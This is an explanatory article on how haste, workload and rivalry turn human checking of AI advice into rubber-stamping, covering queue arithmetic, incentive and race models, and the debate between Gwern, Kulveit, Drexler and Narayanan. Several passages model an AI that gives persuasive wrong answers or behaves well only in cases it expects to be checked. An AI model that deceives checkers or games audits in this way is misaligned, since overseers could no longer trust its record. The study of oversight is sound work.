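# Decision speed, competition and the human checking of AI advice

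## The argument that haste and rivalry defeat human checking

In human checking of AI advice, an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In a hospital, for example, software marks a shadow on a chest scan as a probable tumour, but no treatment starts until a radiologist has examined the scan, decided whether the software is right and signed a report. Many proposals for safer AI extend this arrangement to much more serious decisions, on the grounds that people need not trust a machine if they can check its advice. Critics reply that the check fails when people must decide faster than they can verify the advice, or when their rivals gain by not verifying it.

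Verification, or checking, means testing a piece of AI advice against evidence or reasoning that does not come from the AI, before acting on it. A radiologist who reads only the software's explanation of a mark it made on a scan has not verified the mark, because the explanation comes from the same source; the radiologist would have to read the scan afresh. Checking time is the time a competent person needs to verify one piece of advice to a stated standard. For a chest scan, it might be four minutes if the standard is to find whatever a careful unaided reader would find. The standard has to be stated because lowering it makes nearly any check faster.

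Whether the radiologist has those four minutes depends partly on the decision window, the time from receiving advice until nobody can change the decision about whether to act on it. For a slow-growing tumour the window is weeks, and for a suspected stroke it is minutes. It also depends on the decision tempo, the number of decisions that people must make in a given time. A radiologist who must read thirty scans an hour has an average of only two minutes for each, even if no single scan is urgent.

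A human is in the loop when a system's recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the phrase more loosely in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, including people who label data or give feedback. The dispute about haste concerns the narrow sense, in which a person must approve a recommendation before it takes effect.

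Rubber-stamping is approving advice without an examination that could have led to its rejection. Automation bias, which can cause rubber-stamping, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist may stop looking when the software marks nothing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a radiologist who, after the hundredth accurately flagged scan, drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the software's output. It also cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. But even a radiologist who thoroughly distrusts the software will rubber-stamp if she has ten seconds per scan. Whether people had time to check is therefore a separate question from whether they checked when they had time.

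### Advice that people can check

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a well-known early statement of the position this argument attacks when he introduced the idea of "tool" AI in 2011. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes him at length before arguing against him. Karnofsky's model is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route chooses another. In his account, most software calculates which action would score highest, then either executes it, as an agent, or displays it, as a tool. Since programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build very capable systems and leave the execution out.

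Two safety claims about AI advice often appear together. The first is that a tool has no motive to trick its user, and the second is that bad advice does limited harm anyway because a person decides whether to act on it. The objection from haste disputes the second claim, which much current practice relies on. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems across 26 domains, which found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

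According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and some way to change the result. Without these, a reviewer's approval is mostly a formality. Haste takes away the time and usually some of the evidence too, because reviewers need most of that time to gather it.

### The objection in six steps

Different authors stress different parts of the objection. Put together, it runs as follows.

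1. Checking takes time.
2. Some decision windows are shorter than the checking time, or the tempo is too high for the available reviewers.
3. Where actors compete, one who skips the check acts sooner than one who performs it.
4. Those who keep checking lose ground to those who do not, or copy them.
5. Approval becomes a formality. A person still signs, perhaps because the law requires a signature, but no longer examines.
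6. Safety then rests on the AI itself: on whether its advice is sound and whether it misleads anyone.

Step 6 makes this an objection to the whole proposal rather than a complaint about working conditions. The check was meant to spare people from having to settle whether the AI was trustworthy.

The list contains two arguments. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 form one that depends on events moving quickly but not on rivals, while steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 form one that depends on competition but not on an emergency. Showing that markets reward careful firms would therefore not weaken the first argument, and showing that true emergencies are rare would not weaken the second.

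Step 1 also applies more to some tasks than to others. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, as Gwern notes of certain mathematical problems. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in uses such as chat, images and short bursts of code, where a person can verify the output in seconds. They expect problems with longer and higher-stakes tasks, where deploying unverified output can become privately rational. Better tools can cut checking time, though possibly without reducing errors. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an AI agent's work helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

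The move from step 3 to step 4 is the most open to doubt. It holds only if the benefit of acting sooner outweighs the harm from the mistakes that the check would have caught.

### How a queue forms

Volume alone can defeat checking, without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose an AI system issues 60 recommendations an hour and each takes 10 minutes to verify. Every hour then brings 600 minutes of checking, and one reviewer supplies 60 minutes of work an hour:

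$$\text{reviewers needed} = \text{decision tempo} \times \text{checking time} = 60 \text{ per hour} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ hour} = 10$$

Ten is a minimum that allows no breaks. If recommendations arrive irregularly, a team of ten will fall further and further behind, because it has no spare capacity to clear the backlog from each busy spell.

If a system makes 60 recommendations an hour and each takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer can properly check six an hour while the other 54 join the queue. After an eight-hour shift, 432 are waiting, which is 72 hours of work. The reviewer can keep up only by spending one minute on each, and most approvals at that speed will be given without a proper check. If the vendor then makes the system ten times faster, the organisation will need 100 reviewers instead of ten to check every recommendation properly.

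*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and points out that it goes unnoticed because it can exist long before any failure gets through. Mitchell and colleagues describe the version familiar to users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Users approve one prompt after another to keep the agent running, until they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

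Hiring more people lets an organization keep up when decisions arrive quickly, but it doesn't help when each decision is due before a check can be finished, unless the check can be split up. A hundred reviewers cannot finish a ten-minute check in three minutes unless they can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time.

Another option is to check only some of the advice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 60 recommendations an hour and ten minutes per check, the first system would need four reviewers and the second three, while checking everything would take ten. But a 76% target is far too low for advice about tumours or missiles, and selective checking depends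 on knowing which recommendations to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests sorting by stakes and requiring prior approval only for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people.

### Imposed and chosen haste

Imposed haste is a short decision window set by events, as when an air-defence officer must decide before a missile arrives. Chosen haste is a short window that an actor sets for itself to keep up with or beat rivals. A trading firm, for example, could take an hour over every order if it were willing to lose trades.

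The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy. In principle, a limit on speed or a duty to check can reduce chosen haste if it binds all competitors at once, because no firm then loses ground by checking. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading at a level fixed in advance when prices move faster than people can think. It treats the speed of AI development as haste of this kind, a choice made under pressure: "checking takes time, and time is what the race does not allow." A common rule cannot slow a missile already in the air, so people have to check the sensors, software and standing orders beforehand.

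In practice, imposed and chosen haste overlap. A state that buys faster missiles to get ahead of a rival chooses haste, but it imposes haste on the rival's officers, who then have less time to decide. Organisations also have reasons to describe deadlines they set themselves as necessary. A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the decision-maker had waited long enough to check. The haste was imposed if the event itself would have caused the harm, and chosen if the only harm would have been a rival's gain.

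### Gwern and Kulveit on the pressure to drop the check

Gwern's essay offers two reasons why AIs that only advise will lose out to AIs that act. One, which has little to do with haste, is that systems able to take actions will also learn better. The other is economic, and it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of any process made of successive steps. Let the human check take up a share *h* of the total time, and let the AI's part become *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

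$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the AI becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

The pressure to drop human checking grows over time as AI gets faster. Suppose the AI takes ten minutes to prepare a recommendation and a person takes ten to check it. Dropping the check makes the process twice as fast. Once the AI needs only one minute and the person still needs ten, dropping the check makes the process eleven times as fast.

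This is true wherever the check has to finish before anything else can happen. Whether speed decides who wins is a separate question, and Gwern chose an industry where it very nearly does. In another of his examples, an AI proposes drug candidates and doctors run the medical trials. That example counts against the argument, because nobody treats the trials as an avoidable delay.

Gwern also cites "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team. The human's role shrank from choosing the moves to choosing among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007, in his account, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. The human had become the worse player, which is a reason to drop the human at any speed, so the example is not evidence about haste. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of AI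 agents, but says "the pressure will always be there."

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on rivalry. It describes how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. It argues that companies that maintain strict human oversight would likely be at a significant disadvantage to those that cede control to AI, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation face the same pressure from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight could work even without this pressure, because AI labour will likely be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. Where officials do review the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy, they may need more AI to do so.

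These are forecasts about systems more capable than those of early 2025. The passage on companies gives no example of a firm that kept its checks and lost. A version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a position paper, which is a format for arguing a view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The six steps assume less. A reader can accept that rivalry reduces human checking to a formality in some industries without believing that humanity will permanently lose control of its affairs.

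### The case that people keep control

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts much of the objection for tactical tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading, where he expects competition to put AI in direct control. He argues that strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria are often ambiguous. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader gets most of the benefit without giving up the choice. People can also deliberate in advance about responses that must be fast. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for a very swift counterstrike.

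Drexler applies similar reasoning to AI research, one of the areas where critics most fear a race. He separates participation, in which people work inside the research process and can delay it, from guidance, in which they set its objectives, and monitoring, in which they watch for trouble. Guidance and monitoring can run alongside the process, so competitors gain no speed by dropping them. That seems right for guidance, but monitoring is harder because someone still has to understand an alarm and act on it before the damage is done. The queue arithmetic applies to alarms as well.

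Drexler's answer is weakest when time really is short. He writes that a decision-maker under pressure could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice". The person keeps the authority, but as in step 6 of the argument, nobody has verified the options, and the presumption that they are excellent rests entirely on the AI.

Drexler's partial remedy is to build advisers with no incentive to manipulate. Suppose *p* is the probability that a client follows some advice and *v* is the value of the result if the client does. An adviser optimised for results is in effect maximising *p* × *v*, and can raise its score by making bad advice more persuasive. An adviser optimised for *v* alone gains nothing from persuasion. But Drexler expects competition among suppliers of advice to work against such advisers, because suppliers whose success depends on demand will do better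 with advice that appeals to clients.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the pace that this argument assumes. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods, building products and getting organisations to adopt them, and argues that each stage has its own speed limits. They expect transformative effects to take decades, with control staying mainly in the hands of people and organisations. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, which would make checking a substantial part of human work.

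They also deny that competition must erode safety. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, reports their view that markets can reward safety when people can trace a harm to its source and liability is clear, as in aviation and self-driving cars. Without those conditions, safety can go unrewarded, as in social media. This directly challenges step 4, because it predicts that human checking should survive where harms are traceable and liability is clear.

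Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold to the argument after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may well accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They want faster trials and serious reform of institutions generally. Current trials are relevant here because drug companies compete hard and still check at enormous length. They do so because the law stops all of them from selling drugs they have not tested.

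Adoption is not slow everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Even where adoption is slow, that is weak evidence about what staff do afterwards, because a company can spend five years deciding to buy a system and then approve its output in seconds.

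### Which evidence bears on which step

Laboratory experiments can shorten the time for a decision while keeping the task the same, so they are the cleanest test of whether lack of time makes people accept wrong advice (steps 2 and 5). By including a group with plenty of time, they can also show how much acceptance has nothing to do with haste. The histories of nuclear alarms and air defence provide real cases in which people had only minutes to decide and the haste was mostly imposed. Records of military targeting can help show whether approval becomes a formality. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases in which officers approved an AI system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, though a short approval does not by itself show whether the officer could have taken longer. Cases from software and office work test the same step where people usually have longer to decide, so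 a failure to check there suggests that the cause is volume, habit or chosen haste.

Steps 3 and 4 need evidence about rivals. Mathematical models can show under what conditions skipping the check spreads from one competitor to the rest, but not whether real competitors face those conditions. Experiments on rivalry can show whether people who fall behind start to cut corners. Financial markets provide evidence from the fastest decisions, as well as working examples of rules that all competitors share. Most of the critics worry about the conduct of AI developers, which is harder to interpret because a developer may have several reasons for shortening its testing.

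Studies of human checking cannot settle step 6. If the other steps hold in some domain, the remaining questions are how often the AI is wrong and whether it ever misleads, and answering them requires testing the AI.

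## When one decision-maker gains by skipping the check

A person can have good reason to approve AI advice unchecked, even without competitors or automation bias. Checking takes effort, and if the AI is fairly reliable, most of that effort goes into advice that was already right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how reliable the AI is and does whatever benefits them most. Under some conditions in the model, that means approving the advice without checking it.

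The worker chooses whether to do the task by hand or delegate it to the AI. After delegating, the worker chooses how much effort *s* to spend on checking, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most thorough check available). If the check finds an error, the worker discards the AI's answer and does the task by hand.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $p_a$ | probability that the AI gets the task right | 0.65 |
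| $p_w$ | probability that the worker gets it right by hand | 0.75 |
| $b$ | worker's benefit from a correct result | 8 |
| $l$ | worker's loss from a wrong result | 6 |
| $C_w$ | worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| $C_v(s)$ | worker's cost of checking with effort $s$ | $s$ |
| $\alpha$ | worker's skill at checking | 1 |
| $\varphi(s)$ | probability that effort $s$ exposes an AI error, if there is one | $1 - \frac{1}{1+2\alpha s}$ |

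Costs and benefits share one arbitrary unit. For a worker who has delegated, the value of checking is

$$(1-p_a)\,\big((b+l)\,p_w - C_w\big)\,\varphi(s) - C_v(s)$$

The AI is wrong with probability $1-p_a$, and the check exposes the error with probability $\varphi(s)$. The worker then gets a second attempt, which costs $C_w$ and succeeds with probability $p_w$. Success is worth $b+l$ because it replaces a loss with a benefit. The last term is the cost of the check.

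### A worked example

The values in the table come from Huang and colleagues' illustration, with $C_w$ set for a worker of medium speed. The results below are new calculations using their formula, not figures from their paper.

An exposed error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, and the AI is wrong 35% of the time, so checking is worth $2.8\,\varphi(s) - s$. The worker adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in:

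$$\frac{2.8 \times 2}{(1+2s)^2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.68$$

At that effort the check catches 58% of the AI's errors.

Time pressure can affect this calculation in two ways. A deadline caps *s*, however much the worker wants to check. If the worker's time becomes more valuable, the worker can still check but is less willing to.

| Situation | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Tasks done correctly |
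|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |
| Deadline allows only 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% | 74% |
| Checking time costs twice as much | 0.34 | 40% | 76% |
| No check at all | 0 | 0% | 65% |

The worker alone gets 75% right when given enough time. Under the deadline, the worker and the AI together do slightly worse than that.

A more accurate AI weakens the case for checking much more than either kind of haste does. When accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the multiplier falls from 2.8 to 0.4, and even the first moment of checking is worthwhile only if skill α exceeds 1.25, up from 0.18. Huang and colleagues limit skill to between 0 and 1 in this illustration, so no worker of this speed would check the better AI at all, with or without a deadline.

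### Sudden switches

Huang and colleagues stress that small differences between workers can produce sharply different behaviour. In their basic model, however, the step from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual. A worker whose skill is 0.2, just over the threshold, checks a little and catches about 5% of errors.

The step becomes a jump when a little checking is nearly useless, for instance because a reviewer has to understand the whole case before she can spot an error. One of the paper's extensions models this with the detection function $1 - e^{-\alpha s^2}$, which is almost flat near zero. With the other values unchanged, the worker does no checking until skill reaches about 0.44 and then switches straight to full effort.

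A deadline reduces the share of errors caught far more in this version. A worker with skill 1 and plenty of time catches 63% of errors. If the deadline allows less than about 0.38 of effort, the check isn't worth starting, so with a limit of 0.25 the worker catches nothing. In the earlier version, the worker still caught a third at that limit. Much expert review is probably closer to this version, though the paper offers no evidence for this.

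The basic model does contain another jump, from working by hand to delegating. For example, a faster worker who needs 1.25 units to do the task by hand will do everything by hand if their checking skill is just below 0.25, and get 75% right. Just above 0.25, the worker delegates everything, catches 22% of the AI's errors and gets 71% right. The extra skill lowers accuracy because the worker starts delegating before their checks catch enough errors to match working by hand. A better AI can have the same effect. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker with a checking skill of 0.1 stops working by hand and approves everything, and the accuracy of the results falls from 75% to 70%.

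### The worker's interest and the institution's

This matters mainly because the worker doesn't bear all the consequences. In the illustration, the institution gains 14 from a correct result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. Unchecked delegation therefore leaves the original worker 1.10 better off than working by hand, and the institution 1.85 worse off. The worker gains because the 2.5 saved in effort exceeds the 1.4 lost in expected results.

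If workers do the amount of checking that is best for them, both they and the institution gain from the AI, but the two disagree about when checking should stop. A worker with skill 1 stops once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, while the institution wants some checking until about 99.2%. Between those two levels, the institution can learn very little from a signature on the form.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a matching condition from a simpler model. In Huang and colleagues' symbols, a person does better to accept the AI's answer than to work the problem out whenever

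$$p_a \ge p_w - \frac{C_w}{b+l}$$

The fraction in the example is 0.18, so a worker who is right 75% of the time gains by accepting the answers of any AI that is right more than 57% of the time.

In a separate extension, Huang and colleagues give the worker a time budget that must cover either doing the work by hand or checking the AI's output. Working by hand usually takes longer, so a tight budget rules it out first. In the worked example, any budget between 0.68 and 2.5 allows the check but not the work by hand. When they set the budget at 0.6, some workers who would have avoided the AI switched to approving its output unchecked.

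The budget leaves out the time needed to redo a task after the check finds an error, which makes the extension too optimistic about emergencies. An officer who spots a faulty recommendation with ten seconds left can reject it but can't produce a better one. If rejecting it is as dangerous as following it, catching the error helps very little.

The paper uses little real data. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, and estimated that the clinician spent about 90% of the maximum checking effort but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. They inferred those numbers by assuming that the clinician behaved as the model predicts, so the exercise can't test the model. The estimates also depend on an adjustment to the recorded times, which were longer with the AI than without it.

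### Paying people to check

If an unbiased worker skips the check because it isn't worthwhile for them, an institution can reward checking. Huang and colleagues consider a reward proportional to effort. In their worked example, a reward of 0.2 per unit raises the share of errors caught from 58% to 62%, and the institution still gains slightly after paying it. With the 95%-accurate AI, the skill a worker needs for checking to be worthwhile drops from 1.25 to 1.0. These gains are modest, and they require the institution to observe effort. It can easily log how long a case stayed open on the screen, but that isn't the same as effort.

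Such a reward can't help a worker whom the deadline already limits to 0.25, because it only helps where people have time to check the advice and don't use it.

Paying a worker for correct results avoids the need to observe effort, but it becomes very expensive as the AI improves, and most of the pay is for answers the AI got right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In the paper's simplest setting, getting a worker to catch half the AI's errors takes a payment of 10 per correct answer when the AI errs 5% of the time, and 100 when it errs 0.5%.

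Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first formalised this problem as the "human-AI contracting paradox". A firm facing it may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show the worker a wrong AI answer in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for catching it. In the same simple setting, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 also gets the worker to catch half of all errors. This costs about 0.25 per task in bonuses, and the cost doesn't rise as the AI improves. The planted errors have to look like the AI's natural ones, or workers will learn to look only for the fakes. Yin and colleagues assume that workers respond rationally to pay and have not observed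 how real workers respond.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each shown with an AI's suggested label. For each image, participants could accept the label or go to another screen and choose one independently. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a flat 3-pence bonus if they had chosen it independently. A third earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus, but the bonus applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

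Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the label outright, from 51% to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 64.3% to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one, although the targeted bonus raised it from 50% to 57% on the images that people classify better than the AI. Under the flat bonus, participants often took the independent route and then entered the AI's label anyway. Some will have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money, so an institution that pays for the appearance of checking should expect some people to pretend to check.

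### When skipping the check is right

The same formula shows that in some cases nobody should want a check. With the 95%-accurate AI, a worker with skill 1 who checked as thoroughly as possible would raise the success rate from 95% to 97.5%. If a wrong answer is easy to correct, this gain may well not justify the effort.

Delay strengthens the case. Suppose that each unit of checking also harms someone by postponing the decision, as it might with a suspected stroke. Even with the 65%-accurate AI, checking stops being worthwhile once effort and delay together cost 5.6 times what effort alone did. (A rival who may act first adds a cost of the same form.)

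Huang and colleagues' model also leaves out the harm that checking does when people overrule a correct AI answer. Its workers sometimes miss AI errors but never make this mistake, and the researchers dropped the cases in which the clinician in their data made it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much this can matter. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them the probability of truth that GPT-4o assigned to each. People did better than the AI when that probability was close to 50%. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI, mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true or certainly false than on those it rated about 50% likely to be true.

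Letting the AI decide without human input when it was confident raised predicted accuracy from 73.5% to 75.1%, and a second experiment confirmed the predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that, with a leading model from mid-2026, the best division of labour between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI.

This is good evidence that a rule of checking everything can make decisions worse, but it comes from a forgiving setting in which every mistake counted equally and none affected the next statement. Skipping checks was also safe because the researchers had already calibrated the AI's probabilities against about 42,000 statements that other people had checked and labelled true or false.

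### Errors that are rare, shared or strategic

In the formula, the value of checking stays about the same if errors become ten times rarer and ten times more harmful. But for an AI that errs once in a thousand cases, the worker in the example would check only if they personally stood to lose about 660 from a mistake, compared with 6 before. A worker's loss can't grow that much, because an employee has only one job to lose. The institution or the public bears the rest, so the gap between the worker's interest and everyone else's is widest when the stakes are highest.

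Someone also has to know that the error rate is one in a thousand. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independently checked cases with no errors, and those cases have to resemble the one that might end in disaster. Selective checking doesn't solve this problem. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops rules for reviewing as few decisions as possible while capping the share of errors that escape review. The cap doesn't account for how serious each error is, so the errors that escape review could include the worst one.

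Shared errors cause a different problem, because each decision can look fine alone. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems that are each wrong about 5% of cases. If the errors are independent, about five hospitals will mistreat a given kind of patient. If all 100 use the same system, there is a 5% chance that all of them will. The expected number of mistakes is five either way, so sharing a system gives no single worker more reason to check. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that in a financial market such errors can compound, since every trade changes the conditions for the next.

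Correlation also undermines the obvious way to save time, which is to have a second AI do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two AIs both accept a false claim:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each AI accepts false claims, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent AIs would both be fooled by 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured across 15 openly available models, raises that to about 2.5%, half of what the better AI would have let through alone. A second AI is therefore still a useful filter, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than that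 of an independent check. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation but barely reduced shared mistakes. Their rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and rose slightly with another. Progress may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

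The calculation changes most if the AI's aims differ from the user's. Everything so far treats the AI's accuracy as a fixed number that a worker can look up. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, instead model an AI that gains something from giving persuasive wrong answers, and a checker who decides how often to look. If the checker always looks, the AI behaves, and looking becomes a waste of effort. If the checker stops looking, the AI misbehaves. The two are in balance when

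$$\text{share of good answers} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad \text{checking rate} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

The checker gains $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. The AI gains Ω from a bad answer and faces a penalty of $r_A - r_M$ if a check exposes the answer.

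Suppose catching a bad answer is worth 10, a check costs 1 and false alarms cost nothing. Then 90% of answers are good. If haste doubles the cost of a check, the share falls to 80%. So haste now makes the advice worse, as well as letting more bad advice through. Harsher penalties don't reduce the share of bad answers in this balance, because doubling the penalty halves the rate of checking.

Both players in that model are AI systems still in training, and the balance between them is unstable, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. An AI whose training has finished won't change its behaviour just because its users have become careless. The concern would be an AI that had learned during training to tell checked cases from unchecked ones. Its record would look best in the cases people had checked, and would be weak evidence about decisions made in a hurry.

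Unpredictable checks are the natural response. In a simulated trading firm, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found that randomly spot-checking a few claims, at a fixed audit rate of 0.3, kept a strategic AI trader about as safe as full audits did. If that rate means three in ten recommendations are checked, the other seven go through unexamined. A firm can accept that for ordinary trades, where the threat of a later audit deters bad recommendations, but it is poor protection when a single bad recommendation could cause serious damage.

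## Models of rivals who gain by moving first

A worker with no competitors may skip checking AI advice to save effort. A firm with competitors has another reason to skip it, because a rival may get ahead while the firm checks. Suppose two firms use AI advice to develop the same product, and the first to market wins a prize worth 100. If both check the advice or both skip the check, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips, it has a 70% chance. A firm makes a serious error 2% of the time if it checks and 10% if it doesn't. A firm that makes an error loses 100, whether or not it wins the prize.

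| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | 50 − 2 = 48 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Firm skips | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Skipping the check pays a firm 12 more whatever its rival does, so both firms skip and get 40 each. If both had checked, they would have got 48 each. Neither firm is more likely to win when both skip, and both make five times as many errors. Both would therefore gain from a common rule that made them check. An expected fine above 12 would enforce the rule, so if inspectors catch one skipped check in ten, the fine has to exceed 120.

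This result depends on the numbers. Skipping the check adds 20 to the expected prize and 8 percentage points to the risk of an error, so it is no longer profitable once an error costs the firm more than 250. At a private loss of 300, two firms that check get 44 each, while a firm that skips when its rival checks gets 40, so both check without any rule. Speed may also matter less than the example assumes. With the loss back at 100, skipping is profitable only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 8 percentage points.

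Rivalry alone isn't enough for step 4 (those who check lose ground or give up checking) to follow from step 3 (skipping is faster). Whether it follows also depends on how much speed helps, how many errors the check prevents, and how much of the damage falls on the firm that caused it. Economists and AI researchers have explored these conditions with race models, in which rivals choose between speed and safety and whoever finishes first gains an advantage.

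### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

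Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

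with *s* capped at 1. Safety falls as teams multiply and as enmity grows. It rises with μ, because a large μ means that skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. A runner-up who is Δ behind can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/*e*, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

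| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing chooses a safety level for an average race, whereas one that knows the race is close will cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep what they know secret, although they add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. But each team in their model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, which matters a great deal for the advice about secrecy.

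### Racing at an expected loss

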